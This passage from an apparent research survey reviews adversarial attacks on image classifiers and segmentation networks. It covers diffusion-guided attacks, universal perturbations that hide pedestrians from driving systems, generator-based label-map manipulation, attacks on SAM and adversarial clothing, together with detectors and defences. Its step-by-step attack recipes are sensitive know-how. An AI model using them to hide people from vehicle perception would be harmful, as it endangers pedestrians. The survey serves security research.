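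The victim density $p_{vic}$ is high for images that the classifier gives the target label. The density $p_{dis}$ comes from a generative model fitted to the original image and is high for images that could be versions of it. The attack samples images in proportion to the product of the two densities. A candidate with $p_{vic} = 0.9$ and $p_{dis} = 0.01$ has a product of 0.009, while a less extreme one with 0.5 and 0.4 has a product of 0.2, so the attack is much more likely to sample the second. The logarithm of $p_{dis}$ plays the same role as the distance term in the Carlini–Wagner attack. A density can stay high when an object moves or turns and fall when its parts change, but only if the generative model has learned that distinction.

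Jiang and colleagues named their method adversary preferences alignment (APA) by analogy with tuning image generators to people's tastes. To preserve the photograph's appearance, APA first trains a small set of extra weights, known as LoRA, so that the diffusion model reproduces the photograph even when its latent changes. The attack then changes each entry of the latent by at most 0.4 standard deviations of the noise that generation normally starts from. APA also uses the classifier's gradient during denoising and averages gradients over intermediate pictures, so that the attack is less specific to the surrogate. A variant changes the numerical representation of the text prompt instead of the image latent.

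The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. Transfer is the share of images mislabelled, averaged across nine other classifiers.

| Attack | Transfer | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 32.0% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Natural Color Fool | 41.9% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA, skipped gradient | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| APA, checkpointed gradient | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
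| APA, changes to the prompt | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

APA's prompt variant transferred slightly better than ACA with a much lower LPIPS distance. The two latent versions are harder to compare because the skipped-gradient version used 50 inversion steps and the checkpointed version only 10. Averaging over intermediate pictures alone raised the transfer of a basic version from 48.3% to 62.4%. However, with the transformer ViT-B as the surrogate, ACA fooled an adversarially trained transformer more often than checkpointed APA did (51.1% versus 42.1%).

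Passing the photographs through the trained diffusion model without an attack lowered SSIM to 0.85 but raised the classifiers' average error only from 6.8% to 7.6%. The reconstruction therefore accounts for part of the visible difference but almost none of the attack's success.

### Guiding the denoising

Some attacks add the classifier's gradient at each denoising step. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), Huang and Tang first denoise towards the true class, which gives $\bar x_{t-1}$, and then add a nudge towards the target class:

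$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2 s_a\nabla\log p_f(y_{tar}\mid\bar x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the amount of noise at that step and $s_a$ sets the strength of the nudge. To reproduce a reference photograph, ScoreAdv computes a saliency map $m$, which is close to 1 where the classifier finds evidence for the true class, and blends in a noisy copy of the reference:

$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{ref}_{t-1}.$$

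This protects the object if the classifier relies on the object to identify it. If the classifier recognises sharks mainly by the water around them, the map could preserve the water while allowing the shark to change.

On ImageNet, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time and nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. AdvDiff, an earlier attack that also adds the target class's gradient during denoising, reached 92.1% and 49.7%. ScoreAdv's images had an LPIPS distance of 0.124 and a PSNR of 30.8 dB, compared with 0.169 and 27.5 dB for DiffAttack.

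An attack can also start from a text prompt instead of a photograph. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates an image from random noise and a prompt while steering it towards a wrong label. It switches the steering off once the classifier gives that label, and back on if later denoising undoes the effect. It also carries part of each gradient into the next step. The switch matters more for image quality. With carried-over gradients alone, the images had an FID of 32.5 relative to images generated without an attack. Adding the switch lowered the FID to 14.5.

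*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness of simple guidance. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, while an ordinary classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest image with the target label. The easiest way to satisfy both is often a normal picture with a small adversarial perturbation hidden in it. The generator then supplies a realistic scene, but the attack works much like PGD.

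They wanted images that resemble the mistakes classifiers make on ordinary photographs, where misleading context is often to blame. A ResNet-50, for example, labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. NatADiff therefore adds features of the wrong class to the scene. To make a tiger that a classifier labels "toilet paper", it combines the prompt "tiger" with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". The predicted noise becomes

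$$\epsilon+\omega(1-\mu)\,v_{tiger}+\rho\mu\,v_{both},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the prediction without a prompt and each $v$ is the change that a prompt makes to it. With their settings of $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, the tiger prompt gets a weight of 6 and the combined prompt a weight of 1.5. NatADiff also averages the classifier's output over transformed copies of the picture, which weakens fragile pixel patterns.

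The table gives their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They measured FID against ImageNet's validation photographs, so the FID values are not comparable with VENOM's. "Similar label" means the attack targeted the class whose name was closest in meaning to that of the true class.

| Images | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | ViT-H | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 58.0 |
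| PGD | 99.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.1% | 28.4% | 64.1 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 65.0 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random label | 99.6% | 35.0% | 25.8% | 48.9 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 60.1% | 36.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 68.3% | 45.3% | 51.4 |

A test with transformed images supports the account of hidden perturbations. When ResNet-50 averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies, the success rate of AdvDiff-style guidance with random labels fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, while NatADiff's fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%. NatADiff is slow, taking 103 seconds per image compared with 14 for DiffAttack and 0.3 for PGD. Choosing a target label similar to the true one also makes some errors less serious, since the classifier may only confuse two breeds of dog.

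Diffusion models can also clean images. The defence DiffPure adds noise to an input and then removes it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. It cut PGD's success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.4% to 21.9%, DiffAttack's from 92.5% to 45.9%, and that of NatADiff with similar labels from 99.3% to 71.3%. But the cleaning also causes errors, and Inception-v3 mislabelled 30.8% of the PGD images after DiffPure, up from 11.8% before.

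*IDATA* (2026) uses invertible diffusion for transfer attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker has no access to the target's gradient. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers diffusion-based attacks on images, text and vision-language models.

### When the object changes too

An attacker might start with a photograph of a tiger and change its latent until the classifier outputs "tiger cat", an ImageNet class for a striped domestic cat. The edit may have added a subtle pattern that misleads the classifier, or it may have turned the tiger into a small striped cat sitting in the same grass. In the second case, the picture is realistic and the classifier is right, but a program that compares the output with the stored label "tiger" records a successful attack.

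Other accurate classifiers would also label the image "tiger cat", so this spurious success would appear to transfer very well. These papers emphasise high transfer and good image quality, but both would be expected if the object had changed. FID can't reveal the problem, because the new cat may look real. LPIPS and SSIM compare each picture with its original, but no particular score marks the point where a tiger becomes a cat. Using another classifier to determine the correct label would be circular, since the attack is meant to fool other classifiers as well.

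Collins and colleagues ran into this problem when they varied $\mu$, the weight that shifts NatADiff towards the combined prompt. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate across nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5% and improved FID from 67.7 to 61.7. At high values, however, some images were no longer valid attacks, because they contained both objects or because the wrong class had completely replaced the right one. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting the images.

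They then checked this setting with 22 people, who each saw 60 images from 148 easily recognised classes. The participants saw the intended class in 91% of cases, the attack's target class in 7% and neither in 2%. If the same rates hold for the whole set and every image whose class had changed was counted as a success, the similar-label attack's success against ViT-H would fall from 45.3% to roughly 40% of the valid images. Label changes alone therefore don't explain NatADiff's transfer. The check is limited because the participants knew which two classes to look for, and people might disagree more often about unfamiliar animals or similar breeds. Collins and colleagues note that the AdvDiff paper reported a comparable rate of changed labels, 10%, on handwritten digits.

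Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated images from noise with four attacks, including their own, VENOM. They found that nearly half the images from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser were invalid, usually because the content was distorted or no longer matched its label. SD-NAE still had the highest success rate on the transformer ViT, 50.9%, compared with 35.0% for VENOM. The team concludes that the rival attacks' high transfer comes from invalid images and that only success on the surrogate model is a reliable measure. This is plausible, but it favours VENOM, which had the highest success rate on the surrogate (99.2%) and transferred poorly. The team also didn't have people systematically label the images from all four attacks.

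Their data also show that an attack can seem to succeed because the classifier would have misclassified the generated picture anyway. Some ImageNet names are ambiguous as prompts, such as "drake", which can mean a male duck or a musician. ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of unattacked pictures generated from ImageNet names. After Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues removed the problematic names, which left 466 of 1,000, it still classified only 72% correctly. The success rate of an attack on generated pictures should therefore be compared with the error rate on unattacked generated pictures. The NatADiff comparison instead uses photographs, on which ResNet-50 has an error of 5.3%. Misclassifications that would have occurred without an attack may explain why AdvDiff-style guidance with random labels had similar success, between 26% and 35%, on all eight classifiers other than the surrogate.

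The main experiments for APA and ScoreAdv used automatic scores, not human judgments of what the altered images showed. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers introducing DiffAttack and ACA also relied on automatic scores, while the AdvPP paper used human raters. In their own study, people noticed the changes made by three diffusion-based attacks, but people can notice a change and still see the same object.

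Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that the model classified the original correctly and that most people give the altered image the same label as the original. This excludes the tiger that became a cat, as well as photographs that the classifier already got wrong. The definition also doesn't cover pictures generated from noise, which have no original. Those need human judges, as in the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed.

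## Segmentation attacks that leave a believable label map

The attacks built on generative models try to keep the altered photograph believable. An attacker targeting a segmentation model can also try to make the output believable, for example with a label map that shows an ordinary street but leaves out one pedestrian.

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, sought attacks in which neither the image nor the label map would make a person monitoring the system suspicious, at least at a cursory look. They call such attacks inconspicuous. Their example is an attacker who hides all pedestrians to deceive an emergency braking system.

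### One perturbation that hides pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network built on the classifier VGG16, using street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. The attacker has full access to the network but doesn't know the correct labels, and so constructs the false map from the network's own prediction:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and find every pixel that it labels "person".
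2. Give each of these pixels the label of the nearest pixel that is not "person".
3. Keep the predicted label everywhere else.

The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the network output this map. People usually fill a small part of a street scene, so a plain average over all pixels would mostly reward leaving the background alone. Metzen and colleagues therefore weight the two groups differently:

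$$L_\omega=\frac{1}{|I|}\Big[\omega\sum_{k\in I_o}\ell_k+(1-\omega)\sum_{k\in I_{bg}}\ell_k\Big].$$

Here $I_o$ contains the pixels to hide, $I_{bg}$ contains all the others, and $I$ is the whole image. The loss $\ell_k$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $k$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the desired label. If people cover 1% of the image, $\omega=0.99$ gives their pixels and the background equal total weight, and $\omega=0.9999$ gives their pixels about 100 times the total weight of the background.

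A change that gives one pixel the desired label may make a neighbouring pixel's label wrong. Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero for pixels that the network already gives the desired label with more than 75% confidence, so the gradient comes only from pixels that are still wrong or uncertain.

Computing a new perturbation for every camera frame would be slow, so they computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. They averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images with pedestrians and capped the change to any pixel value at 10 on the 0–255 scale. The pattern repeats one 512-by-512-pixel tile across the image, which makes it less likely to work only on the training images.

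The table shows results on images not used to compute the pattern. "Hidden" is the share of "person" pixels that received any other label, and "preserved" is the share of all other pixels whose labels matched the desired map.

| Weight $\omega$ | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
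| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Hiding more of the pedestrians damaged more of the map. Raising the cap on the perturbation from 10 to 20 barely helped, and the attack then hid 93% of the pedestrians and preserved 87% of the rest of the map. Perturbations computed separately for each image did almost perfectly on both measures, so most of the damage comes from using one pattern for every scene. Metzen and colleagues concede that the map would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection because it looks uneven.

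Weighting the loss still matters in newer attacks. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a physical patch whose effect the attacker can switch, and uses a mask to concentrate the loss on the target object. In three scenarios, removing the mask reduced the reported success rate on SegFormer, a transformer, from 75.5–87.7% to 6.5–10.7%. On DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, the rate fell by less than 3 percentage points.

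The pedestrian-hiding pattern also worked on CamVid, another street-scene dataset, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the others. To test transfer to another network, PSPNet, Metzen and colleagues used a pattern that made FCN-8s output one fixed street scene whatever the camera showed. They measured agreement between maps with intersection over union (IoU), which for each class is the number of pixels that have the class in both maps divided by the number that have it in at least one. The pattern cut the IoU between PSPNet's output and the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the attacker's scene was only 9.5%. The attack ruined PSPNet's map without making it show the chosen scene, so the output no longer hid the attack.

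Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, used the same nearest-neighbour rule against ICNet, a network fast enough to process live video. They computed a separate perturbation for each image, also capped at 10. The attack produced results they call "plausible but wrong". In their two examples, it removed pedestrians from one scene and cars from the other, and they found every other class completely preserved.

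Both teams altered the digital image, which requires access to the data between the camera and the network. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019) points to a more practical method that other researchers had shown, in which a semi-transparent sticker on the camera adds effectively the same perturbation to every picture.

### A generator trained against a frozen model

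Chen and colleagues train a neural network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for each image in a single pass. The attacker gets a perturbation that fits the scene without running a new search for every frame. Training also involves the segmentation model under attack, whose parameters stay frozen, and a regulariser. The regulariser is a second output branch that shares the generator's main layers and has to segment the scene correctly. A training step works like this:

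1. The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, with no value above 10 in size.
2. The frozen model segments both $x$ and $x+G(x)$.
3. A fixed rule turns the labels of $x$ into the false map $\hat y$ that the attacker wants.
4. The adversarial loss compares the frozen model's output for $x+G(x)$ with $\hat y$.
5. The regulariser segments $x$, and its loss compares the result with the correct labels $y$.
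6. The gradients of both losses update the generator and the regulariser.

If $f_k$ stands for the frozen model's probabilities at pixel $k$ and $r_k$ for the regulariser's, the total loss for one image is

$$L_{total}=-\sum_k\log f_k(\hat y_k\mid x+G(x))\;-\;0.01\sum_k\log r_k(y_k\mid x).$$

The paper splits the adversarial loss into two terms, one for the pixels under attack and one for the rest. Because both terms have the same form, they add up to the plain sum above, which weights every pixel equally and has no equivalent of Metzen and colleagues' $\omega$.

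The regulariser is based on the idea that a network must locate the road, the wall and the people to place a perturbation well. Training the network to segment the scene forces its shared layers to learn these locations.

Chen and colleagues tested three attacks, which differ only in the rule that produces the false map. All three target the classes "person" and "rider".

To make an object vanish into its surroundings, Chen and colleagues assign each targeted pixel the label with the second-highest score from the frozen model. They considered using clustering to copy labels from neighbouring pixels but found it too slow. Their rule works when the second-ranked label for a pixel beside a wall is "wall". It could fail when the second-ranked label for a pedestrian is "rider", because the map would still show a person. The paper doesn't explain how the rule handles this case.

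To insert a fake object, the attacker pastes a person's outline from another source into the label map and tries to make the model label the pixels inside it "person".

**Displacing an object.** The attacker removes the real people and inserts fake ones somewhere else.

Chen and colleagues report a manipulated rate, the share of targeted pixels that the attack relabels successfully, and a preserved rate, the share of other pixels that keep their labels. The table gives the manipulated rate first. They attacked an FCN-8s trained on each of three street-scene datasets.

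| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanish | 74.71% / 91.40% | 66.56% / 97.09% | 68.39% / 96.41% |
| Insert | 91.27% / 92.76% | 68.69% / 92.46% | 78.67% / 88.62% |
| Displace | 67.73% / 88.74% | 66.54% / 90.58% | 56.07% / 85.42% |

Inserting people was easier than hiding them on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because a fake person doesn't have to match its surroundings. Displacement did worst, and in their example, parts of the real pedestrians remained in the map alongside three fake ones.

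On Cityscapes, the vanishing attack hid less of the pedestrians than Metzen and colleagues' universal pattern did (74.71% versus 92%) but preserved more of the rest (91.40% versus 86%), probably in part because it gave the targeted pixels no extra weight. Chen and colleagues may also have counted more strictly, since Metzen and colleagues accepted any label other than "person".

Removing the regulariser lowered the manipulated rate of the vanishing attack from 74.71% to 62.87% on Cityscapes, from 66.56% to 54.88% on BDD100K and from 68.39% to 59.98% on Mapillary. The regulariser therefore helps to hide people. The comparison doesn't include preserved rates, so it is unclear whether the regulariser also protects the rest of the map.

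The size of the generator mattered even more. The frozen model has 269 million parameters by the paper's count, and these are the success rates of the vanishing attack with four generators:

| Generator's parameters | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 531 million | 96.34% | 97.86% | 96.09% |
| 10.69 million | 74.71% | 66.56% | 68.39% |
| 2.69 million | 64.47% | 53.63% | 60.39% |
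| 0.69 million | 60.63% | 50.99% | 45.53% |

The results for the three attacks above come from the generator with 10.69 million parameters. The rates above 96% come from a different generator design, almost twice as large as the model it attacks. Chen and colleagues don't report separate preserved rates for this large generator, so it is unclear whether its maps are cleaner.

They also used the large generator to test transfer between datasets. Trained on one dataset, it succeeded between 92.96% and 97.24% of the time against FCN models trained on the other two. The rate for Mapillary alone is 97.41% in this test but 96.09% in the size comparison. The lower number matches the result for a generator trained on Mapillary and tested on BDD100K, so it is probably a copying error.

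The evidence for transfer between models is weaker. Chen and colleagues trained generators against two versions of DeepLabV3+, one built on MobileNet and the other on ResNet-101, and then swapped the targets. The vanishing attack trained against the MobileNet version reached an "overall success" of 84.36% on that version and 89.16% on the ResNet-101 version. They don't say how this score combines the manipulated and preserved rates. If it counts all pixels equally, an attack that changed nothing would score 99% on an image with 1% "person" pixels. The score alone can't establish that people disappeared after the swap, though the example pictures do show this.

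### The pixels that change by mistake

Preserved rates above 90% look high, but they apply to almost the whole image. Suppose that people cover 1% of a map of 512 by 1,024 pixels, or 5,243 of its 524,288 labels. At the Cityscapes rates for the vanishing attack:

- About 3,900 of the "person" pixels get a new label as intended, and 1,300 remain "person".
- Of the 519,045 other pixels, 8.6% change by mistake, which is about 44,600.

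The attack therefore makes more than eleven unintended changes for every intended one. Together, the unintended changes would fill a square of 211 by 211 pixels in an image 512 pixels high. The rates on BDD100K are better, with about 15,100 unintended changes and 3,500 intended ones.

Whether anyone would notice depends on where these pixels are, which the preserved rate doesn't show. Thin bands along the outlines of cars and buildings would resemble the mistakes that segmentation models make anyway, while a patch of "sidewalk" in the middle of the road would be much easier to notice. People who work with these maps also expect some errors, since Metzen and colleagues' network had a mean IoU of only 64.8% on unaltered images. But Metzen and colleagues thought their maps, with 86% of the background preserved, would not pass closer inspection, and 91.4% isn't far above that.

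The manipulated rate has a similar gap, since a rate of 75% could mean that three out of four pedestrians vanish completely or that every pedestrian loses three-quarters of their pixels. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, some remnants stay where the people were. A braking system that reacts to small clusters of "person" pixels might still stop the car.

Chen and colleagues base their claim of stealth on these rates and on selected pictures. They didn't ask people to judge the maps and didn't run a detector on the images. They cap the change to the input at 10, which is an ordinary $L_\infty$ bound with no perceptual constraint. The attack is semantically stealthy because of the map it aims for. Other work concentrates on natural-looking inputs or, like *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), on backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data.

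### Checking whether overlapping patches agree

A segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to choose its label. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, reasoned that a perturbation computed for the whole image would work less well on a piece cut out of it. Their detector proceeds as follows:

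1. Cut a random patch of 512 by 512 pixels from the image, and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels both across and down. The two patches share between 77% and 88% of their area.
2. Run the segmentation model on each patch separately.
3. Compare the two sets of labels in the shared area. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels with label $i$ in one patch and $j$ in the other, the score is

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{n_{cls}}\sum_i\frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij}+\sum_j n_{ji}-n_{ii}},$$

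where $n_{cls}$ is the number of classes that appear in both sets.

4. Repeat this for $K$ pairs of patches and average the scores.
5. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold chosen on unaltered images, for example the lowest score among them.

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on two gradient-based attacks, DAG and Houdini, against two segmentation networks. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On Cityscapes, one pair of patches gave an AUC of at least 92% against Houdini, and five pairs gave 100%.

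The detector was also tested against an adaptive attacker who knows about it and optimises the perturbation for the whole image and, at every iteration, for $K$ random patches as well. With five or more patch pairs, the detector's AUC on Cityscapes stayed at 99% or 100%. On BDD100K, the lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 93%. A simpler detector that blurs the image and checks whether the labels change did nearly as well as the patch check against ordinary attacks. Adaptive attacks drove its AUC as low as 0%, which means that blurring changed the labels of adversarial images less than those of clean ones.

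Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, because the attacker can't know which patches the detector will choose. But their adaptive attacker stopped after about 300 iterations and could change pixel values by at most 15 steps in root mean square, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

A larger limitation for the street scene is that all their attacks replaced the entire map instead of hiding one class and leaving the rest unchanged. The targets included a picture of Hello Kitty, a single class for every pixel, stripes, the text "ECCV 2018" and a real street without cars.

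A missing pedestrian may lower the score only slightly. Suppose two patches agree on 50,000 sidewalk pixels, and a pedestrian covers another 3,000. The attack works in one patch, where the model labels the pedestrian "sidewalk", but fails in the other, where the label is "person". The average excludes "person" because the class appears in only one patch, and the IoU for "sidewalk" becomes 50,000/53,000, or 0.943. With seven other classes in perfect agreement, the score falls only from 1 to 0.993, which is well within the normal variation of clean images. The detector could still succeed if the perturbation also changed many other labels in the patches, as the preserved rates above suggest it might.

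Attacks that change only part of the image are harder for the patch check to detect. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) perturb an area away from the objects they want to hide. For example, they might change only the road so that the model gives nearby cars the label of the closest background. On the FCN network, the patch check detected perturbations of the whole image with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC fell to 0.71 and 0.57 for two local attacks. They also found that more accurate networks were more vulnerable to such attacks, because these networks use more of the surroundings to label each pixel, so a distant change can affect more labels.

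The check also takes a lot of computation. Fifty pairs of patches contain 26.2 million pixels, 12.5 times as many as a full-resolution Cityscapes image. False alarms are another problem in live video. On BDD100K, Xiao and colleagues chose a threshold that passed at least 95% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate could produce about one false alarm every second.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) proposes a check that needs only one pass through the segmentation model. A second network generates a street scene from the label map, and a detector compares this scene with the camera image. A pedestrian who is missing from the map should show up as a difference. The tests again used DAG and Houdini with targets unrelated to the scene, and did not include a map with one class removed.

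In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) use the segmentation model's uncertainty to detect attacks, including the one that hides pedestrians. In their example, the hidden pedestrians leave a region of high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over several classes. The detector averages the entropy, two related measures and the probability of each class over the whole image, and a simple classifier uses these averages to decide whether the image is clean. Its average accuracy reached 100% for the best combinations of network and dataset. However, averaging over the image could make the signal from one small pedestrian too weak to detect. Maag and Fischer also assume that the attacker doesn't know or attack the detector, whereas Xiao and colleagues tested against an attacker who did.

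A defender can also clean every image without first checking whether it is adversarial. Bär and colleagues combined a denoising filter with image quilting, which replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch with a similar one from a library of a million clean patches. Together they restored much of the original label map after attacks that hid pedestrians or cars, and quilting helped more than the filter. Bär and colleagues caution that attackers have overcome comparable defences by approximating the gradient through the cleaning step.

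Attacks may transfer poorly to models the attacker can't access. Xiao and colleagues trained the same network three times from different starting values and attacked one copy. That copy gave at least 96% of the pixels the attacker's labels, but the same images rarely worked on the other two. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim of transfer between models. The targets may explain some of the difference, since making a second model output Hello Kitty requires control over every pixel, while a map without pedestrians is mostly what the model would output anyway.

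### Models that segment what the user asks for

Many recent attacks target the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. The user clicks on a point or draws a box, and SAM returns a mask that outlines the object there without naming it. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) notes that attacks on SAM differ from those on ordinary segmentation models because SAM's masks have no class labels.

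An attacker therefore can't disguise a pedestrian as part of a wall, but can make the mask shrink, move or vanish. A user who clicks on a clearly visible person and gets no mask will know that something is wrong, but a program that places its own prompts may record that nothing was there.

Early attacks on SAM depended on where the user would click. As *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) explains, later attacks target the image encoder, which processes the picture independently of the prompt. They push the encoder's representation as far as possible from that of the original image. The attacker no longer has to guess the prompt but has little control over how the masks will look, so the results are less likely to be believable.

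*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which presents a universal attack on the video model SAM 2, also mentions localised attacks that stop SAM from segmenting particular objects. These come closest to hiding a pedestrian while leaving the rest of the scene alone. The paper argues that attacks on the original SAM don't carry over directly to SAM 2, partly because of the step from single images to video. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) also cites evidence that these attacks fail because SAM 2 tracks an object's meaning across frames. However, *Robust SAM* (2025) reports success on SAM 2 with an extended version of its own attack, which disrupts features shared by point and box prompts.

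Promptable concept segmentation brings back something like a class label, because the user names a concept, such as "person", and the model marks every instance. An empty result is normal for an empty street, so someone who sees only the output has no reason to doubt it. The 2026 attack aims to fool such models with one perturbation across different frames and prompts, a broader goal than hiding one kind of object.

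Other models learn the task from examples in the prompt and return the segmentation as a coloured picture. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) describes two attacks on them. One of them, Color Hijack, minimises

$$L_{CH}=\frac{1}{3|R_o|}\sum_{u\in R_o}\|y_u-c_{bg}\|_2^2,$$

where $R_o$ is the object's region, slightly enlarged, $y_u$ is the output colour at pixel $u$, and $c_{bg}$ is the colour that stands for background. As the loss falls, the object fades into the background of the output. The formula has no term that protects the rest of the picture, although the attack does confine the perturbation to $R_o$.

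The other attack, Task Hijack, applies when each object has its own colour. It pushes these colours towards one shared colour, so that several people standing together become one region. The output still shows people in the right places, but a program that counts them will get the wrong number.

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, is difficult to apply to models as large as SAM. *Robust SAM* points out that retraining all of SAM's parameters on attacked images takes a lot of compute and can erase what the model learned before. It proposes a defence that avoids full retraining.

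## Segmentation attacks whose inputs look like ordinary data

A segmentation model must assign more than two million labels to a Cityscapes frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. An attacker with full access to the model can change most of these labels without a larger or more visible perturbation than an attack on a classifier needs.

### The smallest norm-bounded change

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a model mislabel every pixel:

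$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i}\ne y_i\ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

where $f(x+\delta)_{k,i}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $i$. In practice, they count an attack as successful when 99% of the pixels are wrong.

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds its single penalty weight by trial and error, which is impractical when each of two million pixels has its own weight. Rony and colleagues' attack instead adjusts all the weights at every iteration. It also gradually stops targeting the pixels that are hardest to misclassify, up to the permitted 1%, because their weights would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the perturbation. After each gradient step, it clips the largest changes to a limit that balances a smaller maximum change against preserving the step.

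On Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues found that the average perturbation was below one step on the 0–255 scale for every model they tested. In one example, a maximum change of 0.53 steps made the model mislabel more than 99% of the pixels. They conclude that segmentation attacks are harder to compute, and that earlier methods overestimated how large the perturbation had to be. The older attack DAG, for instance, adds up gradients until it succeeds and does not shrink the resulting perturbation.

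The change is too small to see, but it may be lost when the image is saved, because an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each change to zero or one full intensity level. The attack also accepts any wrong label, so the resulting segmentation map need not be believable.

Natural-looking changes can be larger and more structured, which can let them survive compression and resizing. This is a better reason to use them than invisibility, which an attacker with full access can achieve without them.

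### Adversarial clothing

Treu, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation*, wanted to help people who post photographs avoid automatic tracking. They attacked YOLACT, an instance segmentation model, which outlines each person separately. Their attack, FashionAdv, changes only clothes, because a shirt can have almost any pattern and people look less closely at clothes than at faces:

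1. A separate model finds the clothing in the photograph. Faces, hair, hands and legs stay as they are.
2. The attack picks the closest match in texture from 140 pictures of garments.
3. It optimises a new texture for the clothes over 200 iterations. At each one, it randomly changes the perspective, blur, colours, noise and JPEG compression, so that the texture learns to work under all of them.

The optimisation minimises

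$$\mathcal L=0.2\,\mathcal L_{adv}+\mathcal L_{inc}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{tex}.$$

The first term falls as YOLACT's confidence score for the person drops and the mask shrinks. $\mathcal L_{inc}$ penalises noise and differences from the original, measured by multi-scale SSIM. $\mathcal L_{tex}$, weighted by $\beta$, preserves the picture's content while copying the garment's texture, much as tAdv does.

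Treu and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 photographs and measured average precision (AP), which here indicates how well YOLACT's masks after an attack match its masks before the attack. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Attack | No compression | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.4 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| PGD | 3.7 | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| ColorFool | 46.1 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
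| cAdv | 26.2 | 44.7 | 49.2 |
| tAdv | 29.1 | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| FashionAdv | 18.4 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

PGD was by far the strongest attack on uncompressed images, but mild compression made it about as harmless as random noise. Compression hardly changed the effect of FashionAdv, in large part because its random transformations include JPEG compression. Leaving JPEG compression out raised AP to 33 at low quality settings.

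The comparison with the other attacks is less fair. Those attacks were designed for classifiers, so Treu and colleagues aimed them only at the part of YOLACT that classifies objects, while FashionAdv also attacks the part that predicts masks. When they restricted FashionAdv to the classification part, its AP was 36.8, worse than cAdv's and tAdv's on uncompressed images.

The evidence that the clothes look natural is weak. SSIM was 0.954 with the adversarial term alone and 0.958 with all the naturalness terms, so the terms meant to make the texture believable barely change the score. Unchanged faces and backgrounds also keep the average high. Treu and colleagues show convincing examples but didn't ask viewers about them. They acknowledge that the attack fails when the first model doesn't detect the clothes, and that changes become easy to notice when that model marks too large an area.

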